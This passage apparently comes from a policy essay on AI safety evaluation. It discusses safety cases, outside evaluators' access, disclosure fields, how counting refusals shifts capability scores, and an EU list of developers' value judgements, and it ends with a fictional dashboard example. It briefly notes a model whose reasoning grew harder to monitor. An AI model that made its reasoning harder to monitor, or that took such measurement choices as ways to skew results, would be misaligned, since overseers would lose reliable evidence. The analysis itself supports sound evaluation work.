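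Defenders of safety cases can reply that a written argument makes bias easier to catch. A reviewer can attack each step and record a defeater that the developer has to answer, which isn't possible with an unwritten judgement that the model "seems fine". This reply is good if the reviewer has enough time and access to find the flaw and enough authority for it to matter. Otherwise, the structure may only make a biased judgement look more rigorous. Apollo similarly worries that embedded evaluators' findings may carry little weight in decisions about development.

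OpenAI says it wants outsiders to check this part too. According to Constantin, its assessors should ask whether the evidence in a safety case is sound and whether the team followed the case's conditions.

### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published later in September, discusses how to make sure that the newly promised access produces useful results. The distinction between access and evidence matters for a dashboard because access is easy to display. For example, a badge reading "independent evaluators on site" would be true on the evaluators' first day, before they had examined anything.

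Suppose an evaluator has access to a million records of agents' work and reads 300 chosen at random without finding a violation. By the earlier rule that gave an upper limit of 3/n, as many as 1% of the records, or 10,000, could still contain one. The entry should report how much the evaluator examined and how, because "full access, no violations found" would sound more reassuring than the evidence justifies.

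OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. These would make good dashboard fields and would give readers some of the evidence that Cotra wants to make public, though not the records themselves.

They would still leave out many judgements that look like technical details. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, gives an example from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. Astra sometimes refused dangerous tasks in capability tests, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, as if the model could have completed the task.

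In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, a model completes 40, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 57% if the tester leaves them out (40 ÷ 70). With a threshold of 60%, only the first method puts the model above the line. OpenAI's choice to count refusals as successes is the cautious one here because it risks overestimating a danger. In a test of whether safeguards work, counting doubtful cases as successes would risk underestimating the danger.

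Martino Lena's other examples concern larger decisions. OpenAI released Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied on the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK AI Security Institute access, a few days before committing to embedded evaluators. Martino Lena thinks such decisions may be defensible, but that developers should have to disclose them as decisions.

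Martino Lena proposes that the EU AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make value judgements. Developers would record each of their decisions on this list and explain the principles behind it. The Office could then compare companies and ask an outlier to justify its decisions. The Office wouldn't tell companies which choice to make, because she thinks it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology changes so fast.

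The list would be useful and easy to add to a dashboard, and a developer could hardly claim that stating how it counts refusals reveals trade secrets. But disclosing these choices wouldn't be enough to make readings comparable. For the few indicators that every developer reports, the regulator should probably choose one method and let developers add a second figure if they disagree. The list would also miss unanticipated judgements, so evaluators should be able to add to it.

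Both ideas could change a single entry on the sample screen. The names and figures below are fictional.

**Illustration: outside check of claim C2.1, extra time to get 200 requests answered**

| Field | Developer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Reading (threshold: at least 60 days) | 100 days | 50 days |
| Evidence | 12 red-team members | 6 red-team members, working separately |
| Choice that affects the result | Counts only complete answers | Also counts answers that give partial help |
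| Access | All records | All answers; no details of the identity checks |
| Possible conflict | Sells the assistant | Uses the developer's models free of charge |
| Conclusion | Supported | Not supported |

Both readings could be signed, complete and honestly reported, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold because the two teams disagree about what counts as help. C2.1 should stay undetermined until the regulator has decided which method to use. That decision depends on how much a novice gains from a partial answer, which is a question for biologists.
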